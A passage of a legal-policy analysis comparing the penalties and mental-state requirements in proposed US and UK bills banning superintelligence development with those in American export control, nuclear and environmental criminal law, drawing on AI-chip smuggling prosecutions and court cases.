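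The risk of scapegoating justifies making executives easier to convict, but it doesn't justify exempting every engineer. Liang had helped to build software for cheating on a test, so he was not a scapegoat in the way that Vasquez arguably was. A more serious objection is that liability could drive away safety staff. The people who tested a model that turns out to be illegal will usually have known the most about it, so under clause 22 a careful evaluator might reasonably prefer to work on something else.

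A sensible rule would punish senior decision-makers for recklessness, and everyone else only if they knew the run was forbidden and kept working on it when they could realistically have stopped. That would cover the lead of the run but not the research engineer. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or trying to make it safer should not count as helping to develop it, unless the tester hides the results.

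People who report a run promptly should also have immunity for their earlier work on it. The UK draft requires the government to create an immunity scheme for people who act in good faith and take reasonable steps to prevent violations, but the immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part", which means Part 4, on enforcement. The offence of developing superintelligence is in Part 2. An engineer's lawyer could argue that the immunity covers anyone charged through clause 22, which is in Part 4, but few engineers would risk a life sentence on that argument. Parliament could remove the doubt by changing "this Part" to "this Act".

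## Penalties in export control and nuclear law

Sanders and Casar's 20-year maximum sentence is much closer to the penalties in export control law than to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, with which they compare it. The two main American export statutes each set a maximum of 20 years, and since 2025 prosecutors have repeatedly used one of them against people accused of smuggling AI chips to China. Developing an atomic weapon carries a sentence of 25 years to life.

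### The export control offences

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, including the Nvidia chips that companies use to train AI models. The Commerce Department decides which items need a licence and for which countries. Section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to violate the Act, the regulations or the terms of a licence. People other than the exporter can also violate the section by approving a forbidden shipment, financing one they know to be forbidden, lying to the department, or taking any step with intent to evade the rules.

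Anyone who willfully violates the Export Control Reform Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and forfeits the goods, the gross proceeds and any property used to commit the crime. Without proof of willfulness, the Commerce Department can still impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an illegal sale of $300 million, the maximum civil penalty is $600 million, while the criminal fine is capped at $1 million unless prosecutors use the general rule that bases fines on the offender's gain. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that officials could impose civil penalties under an earlier export law without proving any mental state.

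After a conviction, the department can ban the offender from exporting anything for up to ten years. It can extend the ban to people connected with the offender, including through a "position of responsibility" in the business. An executive could therefore lose the right to export because of her company's crime, even if prosecutors never charged her. The department must first give her notice and a hearing, but it has to prove only her connection to the company.

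The Arms Export Control Act covers weapons and other military items. Under 22 U.S.C. § 2778, a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, as does a willful lie or omission in a licence application. Companies that manufacture these items must register with the government even if they never export anything, so officials know who they are before anyone breaks the law. The charter system in the US AI bill would have a similar effect.

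### Proving willfulness from false paperwork

Smugglers seldom write down that they know they are breaking the law, so prosecutors usually infer it from how the shipment was hidden. A jury can reasonably accept that inference, since people have little reason to disguise a legal shipment. In the largest chip case to produce a guilty plea, warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictional brand, "Sandkyan", according to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). The conspirators also falsified the shipping papers and hid the real recipients, as FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reported.

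The defence may argue that a trader misdescribed goods to avoid customs duties, or hid a customer's name to keep it from competitors. Prosecutors therefore look for documents that mention the export rules themselves. Chip suppliers commonly make buyers sign a statement in which they name the final user and promise not to send the goods to a restricted country. A buyer who lies on that form will struggle to persuade a jury that she had never heard of the restriction.

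A warning can also help prove that a defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, even if nobody forged anything. John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, worked on plasma technology for Air Force drones and let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student see controlled data. The university's export control officer warned him that the data was restricted, but he took project files on a trip to China. He was sentenced to four years in prison, and in *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit upheld his convictions under the Arms Export Control Act. It held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the technology was on the official list of military items.

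### The AI-chip smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. He and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. FOX 4 reported that he faced up to ten years in prison, while the company could be fined twice its gross gain.

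The general smuggling statute carries a maximum prison sentence of ten years, half the maximum under the Export Control Reform Act. It punishes people who act "fraudulently or knowingly" and does not use the word "willfully", which can make a violation easier to prove. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), prosecutors in the same investigation also charged Benlin Yuan, the chief executive of a Virginia technology company, with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York company, with conspiring to smuggle goods.

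A case in Tampa, Florida, involved far less money. The defendants, who ran a company called Janford Realtor, exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million from China, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). Agents stopped a further shipment of 50 H200 chips.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, who pleaded not guilty. They allege that he and others sold about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to a Bangkok company that claimed to be building data centres in Thailand. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the servers went to China, and the conspirators used a hair dryer to peel the stickers off genuine machines and put them on dummies, which they showed to compliance officers. Dennis puts the value of the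 servers that reached China at only $510 million. If prosecutors prove that the stickers were moved, Liaw's lawyers could hardly argue that the people who moved them misunderstood a technical rule, but his lawyers could still argue that he wasn't involved.

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian company called Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, destinations that needed no export licence. They allege that he knew about the controls and gave American manufacturers false documents about the servers' destination, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. One purchase order was for 27 servers, for about $7.6 million in total. The charges are conspiracy to violate the export control Act, smuggling, and conspiracy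 to launder money, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

Dennis counts eleven people charged in these four groups of cases since November 2025. Anyone convicted is unlikely to serve close to 20 years. The federal sentencing guidelines start at level 26 for exports that evade national security controls, or roughly five to six and a half years for a first offender. A guilty plea normally reduces the range to about four to five years.

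The rules can also change while a case is in progress. Hsu's shipments included H200 chips, and in 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200 to China, as Engadget notes. A defence lawyer can cite that decision to argue for a shorter sentence, although it doesn't excuse an earlier export without a licence.

The willfulness requirement also limits how far up the supply chain prosecutors can bring charges. Some officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company lacked the data-centre space for the servers it was buying. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was no cause for suspicion, and nobody has accused Nvidia of helping the smugglers. Under current law, a chip company that fails to notice a warning sign commits no export crime. If the offence required only recklessness, its executives would face more legal risk, but only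 if they saw the sign and realised what it probably meant.

### Cadence Design and corporate guilt

Most of the chip defendants ran small trading companies, but Cadence Design Systems is a large, established California company that sells software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate the export rules by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology. The United States had restricted exports to the university in 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers were helping to simulate nuclear explosions.

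Cadence kept selling to the university for several years, using an alias for the customer. Its head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Employees in China also hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff, but Cadence was still liable for their conduct under vicarious corporate liability.

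Cadence agreed to three years of probation and to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties, equal to roughly 11 days of its 2024 revenue of about $4.6 billion. The Justice Department announced no charges against individual employees with the plea. People who think companies treat fines as a cost of doing business could reasonably cite this case. However, about $45 million of the penalty was forfeiture, roughly the value of Cadence's sales to the university.

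### Using export penalties in an AI bill

Senator Josh Hawley has proposed applying these penalties to AI. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) would ban Americans from exporting AI technology to China or importing it from China, and would punish violations under the Export Control Reform Act. Critics soon pointed out that somebody who downloaded a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek could face 20 years in prison. That is the maximum sentence, and prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew the download was illegal. Like S. 5493, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

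Borrowing an existing penalty saves drafting and gives judges decades of decisions to follow, but it would work less well for a ban on training. A smuggler has to get chips past a supplier, a shipping company and customs, and usually has to lie to each of them in writing. A company that trains a forbidden model in its own data centre doesn't need to deceive anyone until an inspector asks. Prosecutors would have much less evidence of willfulness, unless the law required developers to file training plans and test results that a guilty company would have to falsify.

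### Crimes under the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows ordinary nuclear work under licence but bans making weapons outside the government's own programme. Section 2131 of title 42 of the U.S. Code requires a licence to build, own or operate a reactor or a plant that produces nuclear material. Section 2122 forbids anyone to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, or to make, buy, possess or use one. Under section 2121, the government itself may produce atomic weapons only with the President's express consent.

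The weapons ban also applies to Americans abroad, so a physicist who helped design a bomb in another country would commit the same crime as if she had done it at home. ControlAI's UK draft, by contrast, covers only activities in the United Kingdom.

These are the main penalties:

| Conduct | Mental state | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule that has no penalty of its own (section 2273(a)) | Willfulness | Up to 2 years, or up to 20 with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
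| Seriously impairing a reactor's safety while building it or supplying parts (section 2273(b)) | Knowledge and willfulness | Up to 2 years |
| Building or running a reactor without a licence (sections 2131 and 2272(a)) | Willfulness | Up to 10 years, or up to life with the same hostile intent |
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon (sections 2122 and 2272(b)) | Knowledge | From 25 years to life |

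Until 2004, a willful violation of the ban on atomic weapons carried the same ten-year maximum as running an unlicensed reactor, with life imprisonment reserved for people who meant to injure the United States or help another country. Congress then created a separate weapons penalty in section 2272(b) of the U.S. Code. Anyone who uses an atomic weapon, or possesses one and threatens to use it, now faces at least 30 years in prison, and a violation that causes a death carries mandatory life imprisonment.

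### Directors and employees of reactor suppliers

Section 2273(b) of the U.S. Code is the provision of the Act that most directly targets individuals inside companies. It applies to "any individual director, officer, or employee" of a firm that builds a nuclear power plant or supplies components for one. The person must knowingly and willfully break a rule, by an act or an omission, in a way that seriously weakens a part needed to cool the reactor, shut it down or contain radiation. The crime doesn't require an injury, and it includes violations that could have seriously weakened such a part if undetected. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of $25,000 for each day of violation.

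Congress added the provision in 1980, the year after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It also ordered companies to post the text prominently at building sites and factories, so that workers could read about their own liability. An AI law could copy this cheaply by requiring a notice in every large data centre and research office. The provision is much narrower than the responsible corporate officer doctrine, since a director who knew nothing about a faulty valve would not be guilty under it. A separate provision covers the staff of Energy Department contractors.

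Section 2273(b) also omits the people who operate a finished plant. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. Prosecutors charged two of the operator's engineers and a consultant with misleading the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about inspections of the lid. Juries convicted the two engineers, who received probation, and acquitted the consultant. The operating company paid $28 million to settle the criminal case against it. Prosecutors relied on the general law against false statements, which didn't require them to prove that anyone had broken a nuclear safety rule. Prosecutors enforcing a ban on AI development might well do the same.

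### Szuhsiung Ho and Pedro Mascheroni

The Atomic Energy Act also forbids Americans to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without the government's permission. The ban can cover work on civilian reactors, because uranium fuel produces plutonium as it burns. Szuhsiung Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised American citizen, consulted for the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Company. He recruited and paid American experts to help it design reactors and fuel, without asking the government for permission.

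A federal grand jury in Tennessee indicted Ho in 2016, in what the Justice Department called the first case of its kind in the country. The indictment accused him of intending to secure an advantage for China, so he faced up to life in prison. He pleaded guilty in January 2017 to a conspiracy charge with a maximum of ten years. That August a judge sentenced him to two years in prison and a $20,000 fine.

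Ho's case is relevant to a ban on AI development because his crime was mainly supplying expertise, and the reactors were for generating electricity. An American AI researcher who advised a foreign laboratory on a banned training run would be doing something similar. The US bill would need a provision like the one Ho violated to cover her, since a ban on developing systems in the United States might not apply to advising people elsewhere.

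The government also charged a physicist, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, in 2010 with conspiring to participate in the development of an atomic weapon and with passing on secret weapons data. Mascheroni, who had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, had offered to help Venezuela build a bomb within ten years, but the Venezuelan official he was dealing with was an undercover FBI agent. He pleaded guilty to several offences, including passing on the data but not the weapons charge, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years.

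Both men received far less than the maximum sentence under the original charges. A plea bargain can avoid a mandatory minimum, because the minimum applies only if the defendant is convicted of the offence that carries it. The 25-year minimum probably made a guilty plea more attractive to Mascheroni, who was in his late seventies. Severe penalties can help prosecutors obtain guilty pleas in this way, but they also put pressure on innocent defendants to plead guilty rather than risk a trial.

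### Testing the 20-year comparison

Sanders and Casar wrote that 20 years is "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Common Dreams reported that Casar went further, calling it the same penalty as for "building a nuclear weapon" without authorisation. That is wrong, because someone who knowingly builds an atomic weapon ordinarily faces at least 25 years under section 2272(b), which is more than the AI bill's maximum sentence.

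The sponsors may have been thinking of section 832 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which does carry 20 years. It punishes people who willfully participate in the nuclear weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power", or knowingly provide support to one. The term means a designated terrorist organisation or a country that the United States lists as a state sponsor of terrorism, according to FindLaw's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats*. Support includes money, lodging and false documents, so someone with no technical role, such as a banker, could commit the crime. An engineer who designed the bomb could also be charged under section 2272(b) and face the 25-year minimum.

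Other nuclear crimes also have a 20-year maximum, including most cases of stealing or smuggling nuclear material under section 831. The sponsors' claim is therefore defensible, if generous, given the words "related to" in their summary. But as written, the bill would punish building superintelligence more leniently than the law punishes building a bomb, though a reader would naturally take the claim to mean that the two are treated alike. A convicted AI executive could in principle receive probation, which the law doesn't allow for the weapons crime.

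Section 2122 requires the accused to know that she is helping to develop a weapon, while the AI bill appears to require only recklessness. Recklessness is less blameworthy, so a lower maximum is quite reasonable. If Congress wanted to follow nuclear law more closely, it could keep the 20-year maximum for recklessness and set a longer one for people who knowingly built superintelligence. It should probably not copy the 25-year minimum, because judges then could not be lenient towards a junior engineer or in a case where experts disagreed about what the model could do.

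ControlAI's draft matches British nuclear law much more closely. Under section 47 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, developing a nuclear weapon without authority carries life imprisonment, as building superintelligence would under the draft. The 2001 Act gives a defence to someone who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the object was a nuclear weapon. The defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Clause 22 of the draft could have used the same wording to avoid doubt about who has to prove what.

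### Chemical and biological weapons

American law also allows life sentences for developing chemical or biological weapons, but of these, only smallpox offences carry the 25-year minimum. Both crimes depend on purpose, because many dangerous substances have legitimate uses. A chemical company can possess a toxic ingredient to make pesticide, but not to poison people. Possessing a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies is a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the owner planned an attack. A similar offence might suit possession of an AI model with strong hacking skills, which a security firm could justify but a toy company could not.

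Broad definitions can also cause trouble in this area. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons statute, and she received six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it didn't believe Congress had meant the statute to cover a local assault. A judge might be equally reluctant to apply a superintelligence ban to a student's modest experiment, even if its wording seemed to cover the experiment.

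### Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

The analogy with nuclear law works well for licensing, since an AI charter would give developers the same clear warning as a reactor licence. Both industries also have few leading companies, because reactors and very large training runs are expensive and use equipment that is hard to hide. An agency can inspect a few dozen sites much more thoroughly than a few million.

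The possible harm is also similar in scale, if the sponsors are right about superintelligence. People who doubt that superintelligence would be catastrophic won't be convinced by this part of the comparison, but they object to the ban itself rather than its penalties.

The biggest difference is that AI has no equivalent of fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that every nuclear bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Fissile material is radioactive, difficult to make and has almost no ordinary uses, so possessing it without permission is strong evidence of wrongdoing. Laboratories can also identify it. American agents investigated Takeshi Ebisawa, a Japanese crime boss who offered to sell nuclear material from Myanmar, and scientists found weapons-grade plutonium in his samples. He pleaded guilty in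 January 2025.

Advanced chips are the nearest substitute. At $30,000 each, Hsu's $160 million would buy about 5,300 H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a realistic rate for training, they would reach the US bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in about eight weeks. One smuggling ring can therefore move enough hardware to train an "advanced" model. But thousands of companies own such chips for lawful purposes, and nobody can tell from a chip whether its owner will use it to forecast the weather or to train a forbidden system. A trained model needs far fewer chips to run, and anyone with its files can copy it.

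Smugglers also evade export controls on chips. Engadget reports that US officials now think China has smuggled in more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. This has led to only a handful of prosecutions, whereas a loss of nuclear material on that scale would be a global emergency.

Nuclear power is a large lawful industry too, but physics separates it fairly clearly from weapons. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, while bomb makers want about 90%. An operator can measure the difference and will not cross from one to the other by accident. An AI developer trying to train a better programming assistant, however, may unintentionally build a system that automates research. American law also defines an atomic weapon by its principal purpose, so a device doesn't qualify merely because it could be turned into one. The AI bills rely mainly on what a system can do, so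 they would catch more people who meant no harm.

The nuclear ban was also easier to impose because the government owned the entire industry when Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. Congress let private companies build reactors under licence only from 1954, and own the fuel only from 1964. No company had to give up a bomb it had already built or dismiss staff working on one. A ban on superintelligence would apply to companies that already own advanced models and earn billions of dollars from them. Their executives would have a legitimate claim to time to adjust, and a strong financial reason to test whether the government would carry out its threats.

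## Penalties in environmental law, with the three regimes compared

American environmental law sets different maximum sentences for the same act, depending on what the offender knew. A factory manager who carelessly pollutes a river faces up to one year in prison, or up to 15 if the manager knew that the pollution could kill somebody. Export control and nuclear law also keep their longest sentences for people who acted knowingly or willfully, but the two superintelligence bills would allow 20 years or life for recklessness.

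### Three steps in the Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act forbids discharging pollutants into rivers and other waters without a permit or in breach of one. Its criminal penalties are in section 1319(c) of title 33 of the U.S. Code. Suppose solvent from a chemical plant flows into a river:

| Offence | What the manager did | Maximum prison term | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation | Never had a worn valve checked, so it leaked | 1 year | $2,500 to $25,000 a day |
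| Knowing violation | Opened the valve to save on disposal | 3 years | $5,000 to $50,000 a day |
| Knowing endangerment | Opened it knowing that divers were working beside the outlet | 15 years | Up to $250,000, or $1 million for a company |

A second conviction for the same offence doubles the maximum prison term. Lying in a required report or tampering with monitoring equipment is a separate crime that carries up to two years.

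The fines don't rise as steadily as the prison terms. A company that knowingly pollutes for 30 days faces up to $1.5 million, which is more than the limit for knowing endangerment. The Act also allows a civil penalty for each day of violation, without proof of any mental state. Inflation adjustments have raised that penalty to about $68,000 a day, while the criminal fines remain at the amounts Congress set decades ago. A large company therefore has little financial reason to care whether prosecutors prove negligence or knowledge, but its managers have a strong reason to care because they face longer prison terms if prosecutors prove knowledge.

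Ordinary carelessness is enough for a conviction at the lowest penalty level. Edward Hanousek supervised a project to quarry rock beside a railway in Alaska. After he took over, nobody protected any more of the oil pipeline along the site, and a contractor's digger broke it while Hanousek was off duty at home. Thousands of gallons of oil may have reached the Skagway River. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction and rejected his argument that the crime required gross negligence. He received six months in prison, six months in a halfway house and a $5,000 fine.

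Knowing endangerment is much harder to prove. Prosecutors must show that an individual defendant actually knew or believed that the violation put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They can't rely on what a colleague knew, but they can use evidence that the defendant avoided finding out. If Congress copied this offence into an AI ban, it would have to replace the word "imminent", because a forbidden training run might put nobody in immediate danger even if the model later helped to produce something catastrophic.

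### Differences in the air and waste statutes

Under the Clean Air Act, most knowing violations carry up to five years in prison. Negligence is a crime only when someone releases a hazardous pollutant and negligently puts another person in imminent danger, which carries up to one year. Knowing endangerment carries up to 15 years, as it does under the Clean Water Act.

For these crimes, both Acts define "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer". As in *Iverson*, prosecutors charging a knowing violation must still prove what the officer knew.

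The Clean Air Act also protects ordinary staff. Under section 7413(h) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, an employee doing her normal work on her employer's orders is guilty of most of the Act's crimes only if her violation is "knowing and willful". For the negligence offence, the protection covers everyone below senior management, whether or not they had orders. An AI ban with the same rule would let prosecutors convict a chief executive who knew the relevant facts, but an engineer following orders would be guilty only if she also knew the work was illegal. This spares junior staff more precisely than leaving them out of the statute, because it still covers an engineer who knows she is helping to break the law.

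The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act governs hazardous waste. Disposing of such waste without a permit, or sending it to a site that lacks one, carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000 a day. Most paperwork crimes carry up to two years. The statute has no negligence offence and no officer clause, and in *MacDonald & Watson* the First Circuit held that a president's position could not substitute for proof of knowledge.

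The hazardous waste law also has a knowing endangerment offence. When Congress created it in 1980, the maximum sentence was two years in prison, or five if the offender showed "extreme indifference to human life". In 1984 Congress made the offence easier to prove by removing that phrase and a requirement to prove an unjustifiable disregard for life, and it raised the maximum to 15 years, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

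In 2000 Allan Elias, who owned a fertiliser company in Idaho, received one of the longest sentences in environmental law, 17 years for knowing endangerment and other crimes. He had sent workers without safety equipment into a tank that held cyanide waste, and one of them, Scott Dominguez, suffered permanent brain damage.

### What a polluter must know

The word "knowingly" leaves open whether the defendant must know that the discharge is illegal, or even what the substance is. Michael Weitzenhoff and Thomas Mariani managed a sewage plant in Honolulu. In 1988 and 1989 they had employees pump sludge into the ocean on about 40 occasions, mostly at night, bypassing the plant's sampling equipment. The two managers said they thought the plant's permit allowed it. In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), the Ninth Circuit upheld their felony convictions because prosecutors had to prove only that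 the men knew they were discharging sludge. The court treated the crime as a public welfare offence, like shipping dangerous acid.

Five judges thought the full court should rehear the case. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld wrote for them that sewage workers do useful and often unavoidable work, and that a person who misreads a complicated permit is unlike someone who keeps hand grenades.

In *United States v. Ahmad* (1996), the Fifth Circuit overturned a petrol station owner's convictions because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict him without finding that he knew he was pumping petrol. Attique Ahmad had pumped out an underground tank at his station in Conroe, Texas, after water leaked into it. About 4,700 gallons of petrol ran into the street and sewers. Some reached a creek, and officials evacuated two schools near the sewage plant. Ahmad said he thought he was pumping water.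 The court also refused to treat the crime as a public welfare offence, since it was a felony.

The two courts were dealing with different mistakes, Weitzenhoff's about the law and Ahmad's about the facts, although lawyers often present the decisions as a direct conflict. A court could follow both by requiring a polluter to know what she is discharging but not that her permit forbids it. The courts disagree over how dangerous or closely regulated an activity must be before they relax the mental state requirement. The Supreme Court later gave Kleinfeld some support in *Ruan*, where it required proof that doctors knew they lacked authority to prescribe.

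If an AI ban punished people who "knowingly" trained a forbidden model, a chief executive would be in Weitzenhoff's position if she had misread her company's charter, and in Ahmad's if she had thought the model couldn't automate research. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most leading American AI companies have their headquarters, while the Fifth covers Texas, where several are building data centres. Prosecutors could often choose between the two states and would probably prefer California.

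### Enforcement figures

The Environmental Protection Agency investigates these crimes and the Justice Department prosecutes them. These are the results for the last five fiscal years, which end on 30 September, from EPA (2026):

| Fiscal year | Cases opened | Defendants charged | Years in prison | Fines, restitution and court-ordered relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 123 | 113 | 38 | $55 million |
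| 2022 | 118 | 114 | 22 | $175 million |
| 2023 | 199 | 105 | 107 | $573 million |
| 2024 | 200 | 121 | 20 | $28 million |
| 2025 | 187 | 156 | 65 | $602 million |

A few large cases cause much of the variation. Hino Motors, a truck maker owned by Toyota, sold more than 105,000 vehicles and engines with misleading or invented emissions data, Inside Climate News reported. Its criminal fine of about $522 million makes up most of the 2025 total.

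The prison totals are small for a country the size of the United States. From 2016 to 2025, prosecutors charged 1,297 defendants and judges imposed about 713 years in prison, or roughly six and a half months per defendant charged. The average for convicted individuals must be higher, because some defendants were companies and juries acquitted others. The agency's annual totals don't separate companies from individuals. The agency also stopped publishing case-by-case criminal data after 2024, according to EDGI, a research group that monitors federal environmental data.

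Most individuals receive probation or less than a year in prison. In April 2025 a judge fined the J.H. Baxter companies $1.5 million for evaporating hazardous wastewater at a wood-treatment plant in Oregon, across the street from people's homes. The companies' president, who knew about it and lied to state regulators, received 90 days in prison.

The law lets prosecutors charge a careless manager over a single leak, but they rarely do. David Uhlmann, a law professor who had headed the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, studied prosecutions from 2005 to 2010. In 96% of them he found at least one aggravating factor, such as deception, repeated violations, serious harm or operating without a permit.

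Criminal charges rose in 2025, but enforcement as a whole did not necessarily become stricter. Inside Climate News found that about three-quarters of the 61 criminal cases federal courts decided in that period had begun before President Trump's second term. In the first year of that term, the Justice Department took 16 legal actions against alleged polluters on the EPA's behalf, 76% fewer than in President Biden's first year, according to a watchdog group's analysis reported in NPR's *Trump's EPA issues record low legal actions against polluters, watchdog group finds* (2026). At least a third of the lawyers in the department's environment division had left. An AI ban would also depend on specialist lawyers, and a later government could weaken it by not replacing those who leave.

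### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP, which was in charge of the well, pleaded guilty to 11 counts of felony manslaughter, to obstructing Congress and to two environmental misdemeanors, including a negligent violation of the Clean Water Act. It agreed to pay $4 billion, then the largest US criminal penalty and equal to about four days of its revenue. BP's total costs, including clean-up and compensation, eventually exceeded $60 billion. Transocean, which owned the rig, paid $400 million for a negligent violation of the same Act.

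Nobody went to prison for the Deepwater Horizon spill. Prosecutors charged Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, BP's two senior supervisors on the rig, with manslaughter for mishandling a pressure test that should have revealed the danger. Courts dismissed some of the manslaughter counts and prosecutors dropped the rest. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor under the Clean Water Act and received ten months of probation, while a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge. Another jury acquitted David Rainey, a BP vice-president accused of misleading investigators about the size of the spill. A BP engineer and a manager at its contractor Halliburton received probation for deleting evidence.

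BP could plead guilty based on its employees' combined conduct, but to convict the men on the rig, prosecutors had to prove what each had personally done wrong. Many people at three companies had contributed to the accident, so each defendant's lawyer could blame the others. The Volkswagen engineers who went to prison had taken part in deliberate deception, which is easier to attribute to particular people. If a forbidden AI model resulted from dozens of careless decisions, prosecutions of individuals might well end as they did after Deepwater Horizon.

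### Export, nuclear and environmental law beside the bills

The table compares the main offences. Under the general federal rule, a court can raise the American fines to twice the gain or loss from the crime.

| Offence | Mental state | Maximum term | Penalty for companies | Officer provision | Typical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating export controls | Willfulness | 20 years | $1 million | None, but export bans can extend to responsible managers | About 4 to 5 years recommended after a guilty plea |
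| Developing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | Life (minimum 25 years) | $2 million | None | Too few cases |
| Impairing a reactor's safety as a supplier | Knowledge and willfulness | 2 years | None under this section | Applies to directors, officers and employees | Too few cases |
| Negligent water pollution | Negligence | 1 year | $25,000 a day | Responsible corporate officers | Probation or a few months |
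| Knowing water pollution | Knowledge of the facts | 3 years | $50,000 a day | Responsible corporate officers | Probation to about 3 years |
| Knowing endangerment | Knowledge of the danger | 15 years | $1 million | Responsible corporate officers | About 3 to 4 years recommended after a guilty plea |
| Superintelligence, US bill | Recklessness | 20 years | Loss of authorisation and seizure of assets | Company decision-makers | None yet |
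| Superintelligence, UK bill | Intent or recklessness | Life | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover | Anyone partly responsible | None yet |

In the existing laws, every offence with a maximum sentence above three years requires knowledge or willfulness, and the one negligence offence is a misdemeanor. The food and drug cases follow the same pattern, since an officer can commit the misdemeanor in those cases without any fault but faces at most a year for a first offence. Both superintelligence bills combine one of the longest maximum sentences in the table with a mental state that none of the other laws uses.

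People who knowingly break the law don't always face long sentences. A supplier who deliberately weakens a reactor's cooling system faces only two years, less than a manager who knowingly pollutes a stream. The recommended sentences for export crimes and knowing endangerment are also fairly close, although the maximums differ by five years. An executive convicted of recklessness under the US bill might therefore serve a few years rather than 20.

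### Exceptions to the pattern

Other laws do impose long sentences for less blameworthy mental states. Under a federal statute from the steamboat era, a ship's captain whose negligence causes a death faces up to ten years in prison. In 2024 the captain of the *Conception*, a California dive boat on which 34 people had died in a fire, was sentenced to four years. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter under the same statute. But the statute applies only if somebody dies, and it covers executives of a company that owns a ship only if they acted "knowingly and willfully".

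Federal drug law is a stronger exception. Someone who sells a kilogram of heroin faces ten years to life, and most courts don't require proof that she knew which drug it was or how much it weighed. Supporters of an AI ban could argue that a developer should also bear the risk that her model is more capable than she thought. But the dealer already knows she is selling an illegal drug, whereas training a model under a valid charter would be lawful unless the model turned out to have a forbidden trait.

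British law departs from the pattern more often. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men had a stun gun that they said they thought was a torch. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions for possessing a prohibited weapon, which carries up to ten years in prison, because the offence did not require them to know what the object was. Polluting a river without a permit in England can bring up to five years, also without proof of fault. The UK bill's use of recklessness is therefore less unusual than it would be in America, but neither of those offences carries a life sentence.

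The closest American precedent for the Sanders and Casar bill is the law on transporting hazardous materials. Since 2005 it has punished people who "recklessly" break the safety rules, which it defines as acting with deliberate indifference to the consequences or conscious disregard of them. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if a release of the material kills or injures somebody. The AI bill would allow up to 20 years even when nobody has been hurt.

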